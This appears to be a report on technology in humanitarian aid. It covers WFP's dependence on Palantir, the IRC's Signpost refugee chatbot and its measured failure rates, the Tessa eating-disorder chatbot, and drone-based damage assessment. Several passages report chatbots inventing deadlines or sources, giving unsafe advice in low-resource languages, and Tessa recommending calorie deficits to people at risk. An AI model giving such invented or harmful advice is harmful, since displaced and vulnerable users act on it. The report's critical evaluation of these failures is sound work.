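WFP needs armed groups to let its trucks through. A commander at a roadblock may hear that the food convoys run on software from a company that works for his enemy, and he cannot check who has accessed WFP's data. If he believes the convoys are gathering intelligence, he may turn them back or attack them, even if he is wrong. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re: Palantir Agreement* (2019) warned at the outset that the partnership could damage WFP's reputation and its ability to carry out its mandate. This danger is plausible but largely undocumented, and it would be hard to document because commanders who stop convoys rarely explain why.

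It makes more sense to judge a supplier by what it can see and whom it serves than to reject every company with military or security clients. A blanket ban would exclude many useful companies, including Accenture, UNHCR's biometrics supplier. A haulage firm that also works for an army learns little from carrying one load of flour, but a platform that covers the whole supply chain can show where food is scarce across a country. The concern is greatest when the client is fighting where the agency works, as Israel's military has been in Gaza. By that test, Palantir is an unusually difficult choice for WFP, and the case for it has to rest on benefits that a less compromised supplier could not provide.

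Karp has made this harder for WFP. The open letter quotes him as saying Palantir's mission is to "give an unfair advantage to America". A company may say this to please its main customer, but a humanitarian agency that relies on its platform then has to explain the statement to everyone else.

### AI features that arrive in an update

A dependent agency also has less say over how its software changes. Coppi's procurement study for Access Now found that AI often arrives through software updates. It also describes how moving to cloud services has left even the largest and richest organisations financially and technically dependent on their suppliers.

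An agency that runs software on its own server can usually postpone an update until someone has tested it. A cloud supplier typically moves its customers to a new version at the same time, and an agency can turn off a new AI feature only if the supplier provides a way to do so. The agency can object, but the supplier has little reason to act on the objection if both sides know the agency can't realistically leave.

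Palantir now advertises Foundry as a way to deploy "AI-capable workflows", including for users with little technical skill. WFP could therefore add AI to its supply chain without buying a new product. There is no public evidence that this has caused a failure. But WFP's Inspector General's office found in 2025 that the agency's formal governance of AI was still behind the private sector's, though broadly in line with that of other UN bodies.

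Access Now proposes a framework that would make buying software a shared decision by bringing procurement, cybersecurity, protection and human rights under one system of governance. Today the purchasing department may check the price, the technical staff the security and the legal office the contract, with nobody responsible for what the product could do to the people receiving aid. Access Now also wants donors to push for procurement reform, regulators to demand more transparency throughout the supply chain, and local communities to audit the algorithms that agencies propose to use.

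This is sensible, but it needs staff. WFP's 2025 restructuring removed its regional data-protection leads, and its auditors describe the central privacy office as reactive and short of resources. The auditors have lost capacity too. They estimate they now audit each high-risk part of WFP about once every 3.1 years, which would mean one or two audits during a five-year contract. A supplier may update its software many times between audits.

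### Could agencies build their own?

Access Now believes the safest course is for organisations to lead development themselves, using open-source software and trusted outside partners, but concedes that most lack the money or technical capacity to do this.

An agency that builds its own system avoids the supplier's conflicts of interest but takes on all the maintenance and security, with fewer staff every year. WFP developed SCOPE's food-tracking function itself and expected to spend $7.3 million on the rollout in 2025 and 2026 alone, yet its auditors still found unclear responsibilities and gaps in the flow of data between systems. The application that intruders entered in Gaza was also WFP's own, and WFP says that breach had no connection with Palantir's software.

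Leaving data unused can also lead to deaths, if a warehouse runs out of supplies because nobody connected two databases. Cheney (2019) reported this concern, called "missed use", when the Palantir deal was new. The concern is a good reason to have a platform like DOTS, but not to choose a particular supplier or to sign without an exit plan.

For most agencies, the practical choice is therefore to buy a platform but keep the means to leave it. Several agencies could share the cost of an open-source system for the functions that reveal most about where people are, and rent ordinary software for the rest. Donors could pay for the annual exit rehearsal, which no single project has much reason to fund. An agency can get the necessary contract terms most easily before it signs, while the supplier still wants the deal. If WFP has signed for five years without them, it may not get as good a chance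 until 2031.

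## What goes wrong when a general-purpose chatbot advises people in crisis?

A chatbot can send someone to the wrong office in an answer that reads as fluently as a correct one. When the IRC tested an AI assistant for displaced people, about one answer in four failed its standards, so staff checked every reply before a client saw it. The best-documented public failure occurred outside humanitarian aid, when a chatbot run for an American eating-disorder charity began giving diet tips in 2023. There is no comparable public case from a refugee setting.

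### How the service works

The IRC's information service, Signpost, answers displaced people's questions through websites and messaging apps. It has reached 20 million people, according to Annan, but only about 591,000 of them (3%) received one-to-one guidance from a human moderator. The IRC turned to AI because this personal help works but is hard to expand.

A general-purpose language model can write in many languages, but it has no record of an office that moved last week, so Signpost has to supply the local facts. Signpost AI's *A Non-Technical Explainer* shows how, with the example of a man in Baghdad who asks on WhatsApp how to get a passport.

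A program called a router first identifies the type of request. The system then converts the key words into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and searches almost 30,000 articles that Signpost has written for passages with similar vectors. It adds the best matches and 166 standing instructions to the question and sends everything to a commercial language model, which drafts an answer. Another program checks the draft against 58 rules and rewrites or removes anything that breaks them. The man then gets the answer with its sources. Retrieving relevant text and using it to draft an answer is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

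One instruction tells the model to reply that it does not know the answer when none of the articles contains it. One of the 58 rules forbids it to invent sources "unless specifically instructed to", an odd exception for a refugee service. In this early version, Signpost was still building the option to speak to a human.

Beaty (2024) reported in *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* that the pilot worked in 11 languages and used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with Zendesk's customer-service software. The IRC wrote the instructions and the library, but the companies built the underlying products for a general market.

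Other agencies have been more cautious. Alternatives Humanitaires, a journal on aid work, reports that the American Red Cross's chatbot, Clara, follows decision trees and uses no generative AI. A scripted chatbot cannot make up answers, though the ones it gives may be outdated. UNHCR's generative assistant, SHAPE, is an internal tool that helps staff search documents and write reports.

### How one answer goes wrong

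Suppose someone writes to the help line in the border town, "My asylum card runs out on Friday. Where do I renew it?" The correct answer is the registration office beside the bus station, which is open on Tuesdays and Thursdays, charges nothing and requires the old card. A chatbot's answer could go wrong in each of the following ways.

The simplest failure is an outdated entry. If an office has moved and nobody has updated its entry, the chatbot will give the old address and cite an approved source. The person may lose a day's travel and miss a deadline. Even a small library takes a lot of work to maintain. Refugee Solidarity Network (2024) describes a library for asylum-seekers in Turkey with more than 120 questions and answers in ten languages, so a single rule change could require ten edits.

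The search can also find the wrong article. It typically ranks articles by cosine similarity, which for two vectors *a* and *b* is:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. In this example, the first number represents renewing documents and the second asylum. An article on renewing passports is (1, 0) and one on renewing asylum cards is (0.6, 0.8). If the person writes only "my paper runs out Friday, where do I renew it?", the question might be (0.96, 0.28). It scores 0.96 against the passport article and 0.80 against the asylum card article, which is the correct one.

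The passport article tells people to contact their embassy. That is correct advice for a tourist, but someone who fled their own government could reveal their location by following it.

If the library has no article on renewals, the model should reply that it has no answer, but it may instead give a fee or a deadline that appears in no source. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested eight systems on two collections of legal texts. The weakest systems, which used a small Llama 3 model, gave unsupported information in nearly half their answers, while a system combining GPT-5 with keyword search did best. Most of the errors were isolated claims in otherwise supported answers, which makes them hard to spot. If the unsupported claim is the deadline, the answer is little help even when the rest is right.

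Letting a chatbot retrieve reference documents can still improve its answers. *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy, 2026) tested two sizes of the same model on 52 invented profiles of people seeking to work in France. Both versions chose the right type of permit more often with retrieval. However, recruitment is a simpler subject than asylum, and none of the profiles described someone afraid to approach an embassy.

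A correct answer can also be dangerous. Suppose a woman writes, "My husband keeps my card. Can I renew it without him?" The router may treat this as a request for information, and the chatbot may give the right address. But if the office confirms appointments by texting the number on the family's file, her husband will find out. A protection officer, who helps people at risk of violence or abuse, would probably ask whether she was safe before discussing the card.

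Sending every such message to a human works only if the software recognises the message and somebody is on duty. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), most of the child-safety experts interviewed wanted chatbots to connect young people with human support rather than imitate it. Several also thought a chatbot was better than nothing for someone with no human to turn to. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) goes further and argues that chatbots designed to avoid liability by refusing to engage fail people in urgent need. Seven of its authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells chatbots, but the argument is sound, because a woman who gets only "I can't help with that" may not write again.

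Finally, the supplier can change the model without telling the agency. The library and instructions stay the same, but the new model may be less reliable at following the instruction to admit ignorance. A small test can easily miss the difference. If the share of bad answers rises from 23% to 28%, an agency would need to score roughly 1,200 separate answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same questions through both versions would reduce that number, but the agency can do this only if it knows the model has changed.

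### Weaker answers in some languages

Respond Crisis Translation, whose translators work with migrants, and the human-rights research organisation Taraaz tested three models on questions refugees ask about asylum, health care, schools and surveillance. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports 655 evaluations by eight linguists, who compared English answers with answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. All three models gave less accurate and less useful answers in these languages than in English. The Sorani and Pashto answers were the worst, and some of the Sorani ones were complete nonsense.

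One question came from an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor. These can be symptoms of tuberculosis and other illnesses. Every non-English answer listed herbal remedies. In English, Google's Gemini sometimes refused to list them and urged the person to get medical care, but it never did in Pashto, Arabic or Sorani. In another test, a model told a political refugee in Farsi to contact the Iranian embassy. These models were answering without a local library, so the embassy advice is not evidence of bad retrieval, and a well-written library might have prevented it.

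Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small, and newer models have since surpassed all three. It warns that its evaluators did not always check names and laws, so its scores for factual accuracy are less reliable than the rest. Respond Crisis Translation also has an interest in showing that human translators are still needed. These limitations do not invalidate the finding about herbal remedies, but they are a reason not to apply the test's scores to a chatbot launched today.

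Both a chatbot's answers and its safeguards can be worse in some languages. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues reviewed 207 studies for *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* and report that models' ability to follow instructions drops by 20 percentage points in languages with little training data. Signpost relies on instructions to keep the model within its library, so a drop that large would leave speakers of those languages with the worst prose and the weakest protection against invented facts.

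### Filters that cannot check facts

The program that checks a chatbot's draft answer is often a language model too. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani tested three such filters on 30 asylum scenarios, each written in English and Farsi. They also wrote the same safety policy in both languages. In 36% to 53% of cases, one filter, Glider, gave the same answer substantially different scores depending on the policy's language. FlowJudge was much more consistent, partly because it scored nearly every answer leniently.

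In one scenario, an Iranian in Milan asked how many days they had to appeal a rejected asylum claim. The models gave figures of around 15 and 30 days, and sometimes the figure in Farsi differed from the one in English. FlowJudge rated an answer "clear, actionable, and factual", even though it could not look anything up. Someone who trusted a figure of 30 days when the limit was 15 could lose the right to appeal.

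A follow-up, *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, describes a test in which 35 conference participants compared filters with and without web search. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time, but in one case the search exposed a factual error that the filter without it had missed. A search tool helps only if the filter uses it, and while Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched in every run, GPT-5 Nano rarely did.

Filters can also damage good answers. Suppose each of Signpost's 58 checks wrongly flags one good answer in a hundred, and the errors are independent. The chance that a good answer is rewritten needlessly at least once is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁸, or about 44%. Most of these rewrites would probably do no harm, but in each one the software could drop a condition or change a date.

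Using AI to grade the chatbot instead of filtering it has similar limits. The linguists in the refugee test noted differences in tone and empathy in 241 cases, while an AI judge flagged 159. The linguists also often marked an answer's fairness as "unsure", which the AI judge never did. A joint test by government AI institutes, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that AI and human labels differed by more than 5% in six of ten languages, including Farsi, where they differed by 8.9%. Signpost's roadmap for early 2025 included an automatic evaluation tool meant to cut human evaluation time by 80%. Such a tool could make sense for routine questions in English, but much less so for questions in Pashto.

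### What the IRC's tests found

The IRC ran Signpost's assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. According to Annan, moderators and protection officers judged whether each answer was safe, centred on the client and suitable for trauma survivors. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. The model's answers went through a person before reaching clients, and the IRC did not give the model the most sensitive questions.

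The 77% is the share of answers that met Signpost AI's quality standards, not an accuracy rate. Signpost AI explains in its quality framework that it considered scoring accuracy separately but chose broader standards that it thought partly covered it. It added a standard on managing expectations after protection officers noticed the chatbot ordering people to do things. A correct answer could therefore fail for being too bossy, and a kind answer with the wrong opening hours might pass if the scorer didn't know the right ones. So it would be wrong to claim that a quarter of the answers were dangerous, or that three-quarters were correct.

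Human review prevents harm only if reviewers catch the mistakes. At a 77% pass rate, 230 of every 1,000 drafts fail. If reviewers miss one failure in 20, 11 or 12 will still reach clients. Annan gives no figure for how many failures reviewers missed. Working faster may also make review less thorough. A moderator who works 70% faster spends about six minutes on a reply that used to take ten, and some of the four minutes saved may previously have been spent on checking.

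The IRC deserves credit for publishing a failure rate, which few agencies do, and for holding back a tool that its own staff found useful. It reports that it has since piloted Signpost's AI agents in eight countries, and that in some places they answer people directly. It says a system should do this only when it has proved reliable, but its account does not include a pass rate for those direct conversations, which is now the most important figure.

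By November 2026, the IRC was using AI in 20 projects. ALMA, a virtual assistant that explains documents, jobs and local services to refugees and other newcomers to the United States, is still at an early stage. The teaching assistant aprendIA has grown from about 400 teachers in north-eastern Nigeria to 4,700, and the IRC expects it to reach more than 22,000 by the end of 2026. The IRC's forecast of nearly a million children works out to about 45 per teacher, if it counts those teachers' pupils. A wrong asylum deadline does more damage than a poor lesson plan, so success with aprendIA would be weak evidence that ALMA is safe.

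### Tessa: an update that changed the product

Researchers including Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University, built the chatbot Tessa with money from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Tessa could give only answers the researchers had written in advance. They tested it in a clinical trial, and NEDA put it on its website in February 2022 for people at risk of an eating disorder. The company Cass ran it for free.

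Later that year, Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Tessa could now write new answers, which made it a different product from the one tested in the trial, but it kept its name and the charity's endorsement.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, in May 2023. It suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and running a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such advice is common in weight-loss programs but can worsen an eating disorder. Maxwell posted about it online and sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down within 24 hours.

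Who knew about the change is still in dispute. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports both accounts. Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, said the change was part of a "systems upgrade" covered by NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, who ran NEDA, replied that nobody had told the charity and that it would not have agreed. Both could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and Cass never told NEDA about this one. Whether a supplier is liable for such an update is a separate question.

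NEDA had received warnings. In October 2022, the head of another charity sent it screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps, and NEDA passed them on. Rauws said this text came from the original script, which Fitzsimmons-Craft denies. He also said NEDA reported a faulty answer from the generative feature in early 2023. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. Even if Rauws is right, NEDA could have known about one faulty answer without knowing that the software behind it had changed.

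Before Tessa failed, a NEDA spokesperson assured Motherboard that the chatbot was a "rule-based, guided conversation". This fits NEDA's claim that it did not know otherwise, but it also shows that the charity vouched for the software without checking what was running.

Gizmodo reported that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa by then. The harmful advice is proven, but the public accounts do not identify anyone whose illness it worsened. Rauws said that Tessa mostly performed well, that its AI answers carried disclaimers and that Cass fixed reported flaws in less than an hour. But a quick fix helps only after somebody reports the problem, and a person with an eating disorder may welcome the diet tips instead of reporting them.

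The chatbot that Access Now cites as a warning to aid agencies appears to be Tessa. The comparison is reasonable, but it is not evidence that a chatbot update has harmed refugees in the same way.

### Why the silence proves little

Tessa's failure became public because of an unusual combination of circumstances. Maxwell knew enough about eating disorders to recognise bad advice. She wrote in English, kept screenshots and had an audience online. NPR had reported days earlier that NEDA was closing its human helpline, so journalists and former users were already testing the chatbot.

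Someone who misses an asylum deadline may never connect it with a chatbot message from two weeks earlier. They may have deleted the chat to protect themselves, or they may blame themselves for misunderstanding it. If they do complain, they will probably go to the agency that runs the chatbot. Confidentiality can also hide failures. Rauws declined to give details of the earlier faulty answer because they involved a user's private question.

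Some evidence comes from related tools. In 2020, the scholar Mirca Madianou ran ten tests of a WFP chatbot for two camps in Kenya. In December, it gave 27 May as the date of the next monthly cash payment. This was an older chatbot with prepared answers, and Madianou was not depending on the money. Respond Crisis Translation says that machine-translation errors have led officials to reject asylum claims as inconsistent, and that it helps people appeal. Those errors harmed people, but they were in translated documents rather than a chatbot's advice.

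Nobody can measure how much harm chatbots do to refugees, and it could be small. The agencies could learn more than anyone else by checking a random sample of old conversations and asking the people involved what happened next.

### What people disclose, and who keeps it

A question about an asylum card can reveal a person's nationality, legal status and location, and in the example above it also reveals violence at home. People may need to share some of this to get useful advice. Pakzad and Nissani note that displaced people also take sensitive questions to ChatGPT and similar products because they hesitate to ask a humanitarian chatbot. People can still use these products when an agency refuses to offer a chatbot.

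WhatsApp's encryption protects a message only until it reaches the system that receives it for the agency. Readable copies may soon exist on the sender's phone, in the agency's customer-service software and in the records of the company that runs the model. Anyone who picks up the phone may be able to read the chat. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, cannot read the encrypted text in transit, but it can see which number contacted the service and when. Even that information could be sensitive in a country that hunts for undocumented migrants.

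Signpost AI keeps its article library on its own secure servers, but it sends the user's question to an outside model. The contract with the model's supplier determines how long the supplier keeps the question and whether it may use the question for training. Madianou found that WFP had no formal partnership with Facebook for an early chatbot on Facebook Messenger, so it had no control over how the company protected the data. UNHCR withdrew a chatbot it had piloted with Facebook in Jordan after finding legal, data-protection and other problems.

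Aid organizations can also put old messages to new uses. Signpost's roadmap for early 2025 included using a language model to classify its historical messages, which would help it decide which questions AI can answer safely. That is a good purpose, but people who wrote to a human moderator years ago may not have expected it, and doing it without notifying them would be function creep. The same roadmap listed baseline data-protection standards as 0% complete while Signpost was planning to expand AI pilots to ten more countries, though it may well have had other protections in place.

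Volunteers face the same problem with less support. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026), a study of Sudan's volunteer-run Emergency Response Rooms, found signs that what people uploaded to AI tools could conflict with their own stated data rules. The finding rests on three coded passages, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

### Madianou's critique and the case for access

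Madianou argues that humanitarian chatbots reproduce colonial inequalities, because organisations in rich countries design them, test them on people in poorer countries and gain the publicity. She also argues that chatbots limit communication to what the agency already wants to discuss.

When she used WFP's chatbot, it told her that a person in Kakuma camp received 400 Kenyan shillings. She asked why people in neighbouring Kalobeyei got a different amount, but it did not recognise the question and returned her to the menu. The chatbot worked in English, which excluded many older refugees.

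Another of Madianou's examples is Karim, a psychotherapy chatbot that the start-up X2AI launched for Syrian refugees in Lebanon in 2016, reportedly after a pilot with 60 people. The company offered a fuller version in the United States as a supplement to therapists, but she found that it did not provide therapists alongside the chatbot in Lebanon. X2AI later changed its name to Cass, Gizmodo reports, and went on to run Tessa.

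Madianou studied chatbots from 2016 to 2020, and her complaint that they could not hold a conversation no longer applies to the best models. She interviewed 45 people, including aid workers, donors and developers, but does not list refugees among them. Her account of how affected people experience automated communication therefore relies partly on her earlier research in the Philippines after Typhoon Haiyan.

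Chatbots can also give more people access to help. If 97% of the people Signpost reaches get no personal guidance, a supervised assistant that lets moderators answer more of them is a gain, even if it was designed in New York. In Nigeria, the IRC works with state education ministries and builds aprendIA around the phones teachers already have. But a chatbot widens access only for people who can get online. When WFP tested its chatbot in Kenya, 90% of households in Kakuma had a phone, compared with fewer than 20% in Kalobeyei. An agency that closed its desk because the chatbot was popular in Kakuma would leave most people in Kalobeyei without help.

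Madianou's argument about power still holds, even though the models have improved. A current chatbot could explain why the two camps receive different amounts, but it could not change the amounts or take the complaint to someone who can. Signpost planned to count the searches its library couldn't answer so that writers could fill the gaps. That works when someone asks where an office is, but a person who thinks the ration is unfair needs a reply from whoever set it.

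## What have drones and donated robots done in disasters, and where did they fail?

Drones are now commonly used to map disaster damage, and software can grade the damage to hundreds of buildings from drone photographs in minutes. It is much less reliable in unfamiliar places, and in a 2026 exercise one system marked a third of the roads as damaged when nearly all were fine. Ground robots have achieved less. A team that took snake-shaped robots into collapsed buildings in Venezuela in 2026 found no survivors, and the World Food Programme will not try its remotely driven truck in the field until 2028.

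Much of the best evidence comes from Robin Murphy's group at Texas A&M University, which is linked to the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR) and works with Florida's emergency teams. The group is unusually open about failures, but it is mostly testing its own software. Florida also has plenty of drones and trained pilots, so an aid agency in a poorer place could easily get worse results.

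### Mapping, search and delivery

To map a neighbourhood, a pilot programs a drone to fly back and forth in parallel lines with its camera pointing straight down. Software stitches the photographs into an orthomosaic, a single flat image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. Emergency managers can lay this over a street map to see which houses have lost their roofs.

Most drone work in disasters is mapping and quick surveys. Manzini, Murphy and Merrick (2023), in *Quantitative Data Analysis*, counted 281 flights by Florida's drone team in the week after Hurricane Ian in 2022, the largest documented use of drones in a disaster up to then. Of these, 223 surveyed damage or quickly checked for people in distress, 47 searched in or at the entrances of buildings, ten looked for particular missing people, and one guided responders on the ground.

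None of the 281 flights delivered anything. Delivery drones suit small, urgent loads such as blood or medicine. A drone that carries two kilograms would need 5,000 flights to move the ten tonnes of food that one truck can carry.

Searching is harder to automate than mapping. Murphy and her colleague Thomas Manzini explain in ThePrint's *Why drones and AI can't quickly find missing flood victims, yet* (2025) that one 20-minute flight can produce more than 800 images. Even at ten seconds an image, one person would need over 22 hours to check the images from ten flights. Software can scan an image in under a second and can recognise a person in plain view. But flood victims are often under water, covered in mud or tangled in branches, and there are no collections of aerial photographs of people in that state to train the software on.

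False alarms also matter, but how much depends on who checks them. If the software wrongly flags one in 20 of 8,000 empty images, a person can look through those 400 in about 67 minutes, far less time than checking all 8,000. Sending a rescue team through the mud to 400 places would waste days. Murphy and Manzini suggest using current software to find the heaps of debris where victims are likely to be, and having people inspect those images first.

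Developers also tend to test person-finding software in good visibility. According to *AegisBench* (2026), no earlier benchmark had systematically measured how this software performs in disaster conditions. AegisBench adds nine simulated effects, including smoke, rain, muddy water and darkness, to two existing sets of search-and-rescue photographs.

### How software grades a damaged building

Murphy's group built CLARKE, a system that Florida used after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Staff give it an orthomosaic and a file of building outlines, usually a public one from Microsoft. A vision model labels each pixel as no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed or unclassified. The program then counts the labels inside each outline and gives the building one grade. In a simplified case, a roof with 6,000 "minor damage" pixels, 3,000 "no damage" and 1,000 "major damage" would get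 a grade of minor damage.

After the two hurricanes, CLARKE graded 415 buildings in about 18 minutes (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025, *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*). The researchers inspected every result before passing it on. They have not yet measured whether anyone got help sooner because of the grades.

They report accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For the grade "destroyed", precision is the share of buildings graded destroyed that really are, and recall is the share of destroyed buildings that the model finds:

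F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 houses are destroyed and the model labels 80 houses as destroyed, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. Macro F1 is the average F1 across all damage grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. On 4,092 buildings from four disasters that the model had not trained on, its macro F1 was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. The model had learned something useful, but it is not accurate enough to be the only basis for deciding whether a house is habitable.

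A more recent result looks much better. In May 2026, drone teams in Florida and Missouri took part in a large exercise, and a newer version of CLARKE scored 0.834 on 320 buildings, according to *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). However, this score is a micro F1, which pools all the buildings and, when each building gets exactly one grade, equals the share of correct grades, or about 267 of the 320.

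The researchers found damage on only 31 of those buildings. A program that always answered "no damage" would have been correct for about 289 of them and scored about 0.90, higher than CLARKE. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes the same problem in satellite work, where always answering "no damage" can give 75% accuracy. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise could not test the full range of damage, yet they call CLARKE's building assessment "mature", which is too strong a conclusion from this exercise. Eight months earlier, Manzini had told DroneLife (2025) that the system was still in "early beta".

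### Unfamiliar buildings, cameras and angles

A vision model learns which patterns of pixels go with which damage, so it does worst on patterns that are new to it. CLARKE's training images included no mountainous areas, and it did poorly in rural Pennsylvania after Debby moved inland. In the 2026 exercise, it failed to classify a long factory with no obvious damage, possibly because its training images included few large buildings. Shadows in the early morning and late afternoon also caused errors. But it did well on buildings in Missouri, even though that region was new to it.

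The performance of satellite models can drop much further on unfamiliar disasters. In a 2026 competition, teams had to find each building, outline it and grade its damage, using an ordinary image from before the disaster and a radar image from after it. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team that did best on new images from familiar disasters scored 0.513 out of 1 on them, but 0.069 on a Californian wildfire and a Jamaican hurricane that were absent from the training data. The eventual winner scored 0.182 on those two disasters. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) also reports significant drops on unfamiliar data, in tests that included floods in Pakistan.

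A humanitarian agency usually faces a new disaster, so the lower scores are the ones that matter when it chooses a product.

Image quality can change the grades CLARKE gives the same buildings. After Hurricane Helene, a crew shrank its images of Dekle Beach in Florida to send them over a weak connection. Each pixel then covered 25.3 centimetres of ground, which made the images far coarser than those CLARKE was trained on. The researchers judged the resulting grades invalid and withheld them. When they later obtained the full images, CLARKE gave 82.6% of the buildings a different grade (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and Research Directions*).

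They also found that correcting misplaced building outlines at Dekle Beach changed 39.1% of the grades. When an outline is a few metres off, the program counts pixels from the garden as part of the roof. The site had only 46 outlines to correct, and this figure matches 18 buildings, while the earlier one matches 38. Both percentages measure how often the grades changed, not how often they were wrong.

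Images taken from directly overhead mostly show roofs and may miss flood damage on the ground floor. Satellite images show even less detail than drone images. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared the damage grades that people gave to 15,814 buildings from drone and satellite images of three hurricanes. The grades disagreed for 29% of the buildings, and people reported significantly less damage from the satellite images. Without inspections on the ground, nobody can tell which grade was right, and a model trained on either set of grades will reproduce the mistakes in that set.

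The best-documented harm from drone-based damage assessment came from human judgement. After Hurricane Laura, people misread drone images of Lake Charles, Louisiana, which led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired. Manzini and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the US National Academies, which also found that the agencies involved gave up virtual inspections for future disasters. Having a person check the software is therefore a weak safeguard if that person sees only the same image, so somebody has to inspect a house in person before it is demolished.

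### When the software says a road is blocked

CLARKE's road assessment failed in the 2026 exercise. It marked 35.3% of the 50.5 kilometres surveyed as damaged, when the researchers expected about 5%. At one site it classed almost 80% of the roads as totally damaged. The main cause seems to have been that the road maps did not line up with the images, so the model examined the verge or the planted strip between lanes. Tree shadows and dark tar also caused errors. The researchers concluded that the road tool was not ready for use.

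False alarms on roads could send a food convoy on a long detour or keep it from setting out. Missed damage may still be worse. After Debby and Helene, responders immediately inspected places the model marked as damaged but largely ignored those it marked as clear, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025). They therefore tolerated false alarms much more readily than missed damage, though they probably would not keep checking every alarm if most were false.

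Users may not ask how well a model performs. When Murphy's group trained 91 disaster workers from 57 agencies, only one of their questions was about the model's performance. They mostly wanted to know whether the results would fit their existing maps and procedures. That focus is understandable when they have a hurricane to respond to, but it leaves the developers responsible for explaining where the model fails.

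The model is also rarely the slow part of the work. Grading took an average of 3.5 minutes in the exercise, while uploading an orthomosaic took about an hour with the phone network intact. After the 2024 hurricanes, the images took about a day to arrive. Running the model on a laptop beside the drone would avoid most of this delay. But Manzini and colleagues say the person who checks the results must be skilled in machine learning, and few drone crews include someone with that skill.

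### The two collisions of 2025

Drones can also get in the way of other rescuers. In two well-known cases in 2025, drones collided with emergency aircraft in the United States. Neither drone belonged to an aid operation, and only one was private.

On 9 January, Peter Akemann, a computer-game developer, launched a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. Federal authorities had banned drone flights in the area. He flew it at least 2.5 kilometres, lost sight of it and hit a Super Scooper, a plane that drops water on fires. The collision made a hole about three by six inches in the wing, and repairs cost at least $65,169 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*, 2025). The plane was out of service for five days (Firehouse, *Pilot of Drone that Hit 'Super Scooper'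 over Palisades, CA, Wildfire*, 2025). A judge sentenced Akemann to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to pay about $156,000 in restitution and fines (KESQ, *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire*, 2025).

The other collision happened on 7 July, during the search for victims of the Texas floods. A DJI Mavic 3T belonging to the Texas Department of Public Safety damaged the tail rotor of a National Guard Black Hawk, which landed safely with nobody hurt. The drone's crew was about to map part of the flood zone. The city of Kerrville wrongly announced that a private drone flying illegally had hit the helicopter, and The Independent's *Texas rescue helicopter forced to make emergency landing* repeated the claim.

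*Sikorsky UH-60 Black Hawk incident occurred on July 7, 2025* (Adam Report, 2025) reprints investigators' findings, including the drone pilot's description of the rules, which commanders had passed on by word of mouth. Drones were to stay at or below 200 feet, and helicopters were to stay above 400 feet unless they had a specific need to fly lower. Rescue helicopters often need to, which removes the vertical separation between them and the drones. The drone crew was supposed to listen to the radio and descend to 50 feet if it heard other aircraft nearby, but it heard nothing before it lost contact with the drone.

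The cause of the collision is less certain than who owned the drone. DroneXL's *Authorized drone disrupts rescue helicopter Kerrville* (2025) quotes a summary of testimony to Texas legislators that the drone had flown too high and stalled. The investigators' account does not mention a stall or give the altitude of the collision. According to Vertical, radio coordination was poor at the start of the floods, when crews had no common frequency, but it soon improved.

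Stiffer penalties for hobbyists might have prevented the Los Angeles collision but would not have helped in Texas. Agencies that fly drones in a disaster need one person or office to control the airspace for both drones and helicopters. Florida's teams lacked this after Hurricane Ian and often had to stop work because crewed aircraft were nearby.

### Filming people from above

A survey drone photographs everyone beneath it, and a pilot cannot ask a whole neighbourhood for consent before taking off. One set of images taken after Hurricane Helene had a resolution of 1.65 centimetres per pixel, enough to pick out individual roof tiles. In them, an adult lying on the ground would be about 100 pixels long, with a face about nine pixels wide. A stranger probably could not recognise the person, but a neighbour or a local militia might not need to see a face, because they would know whose tent it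 was and could see whether the family had left.

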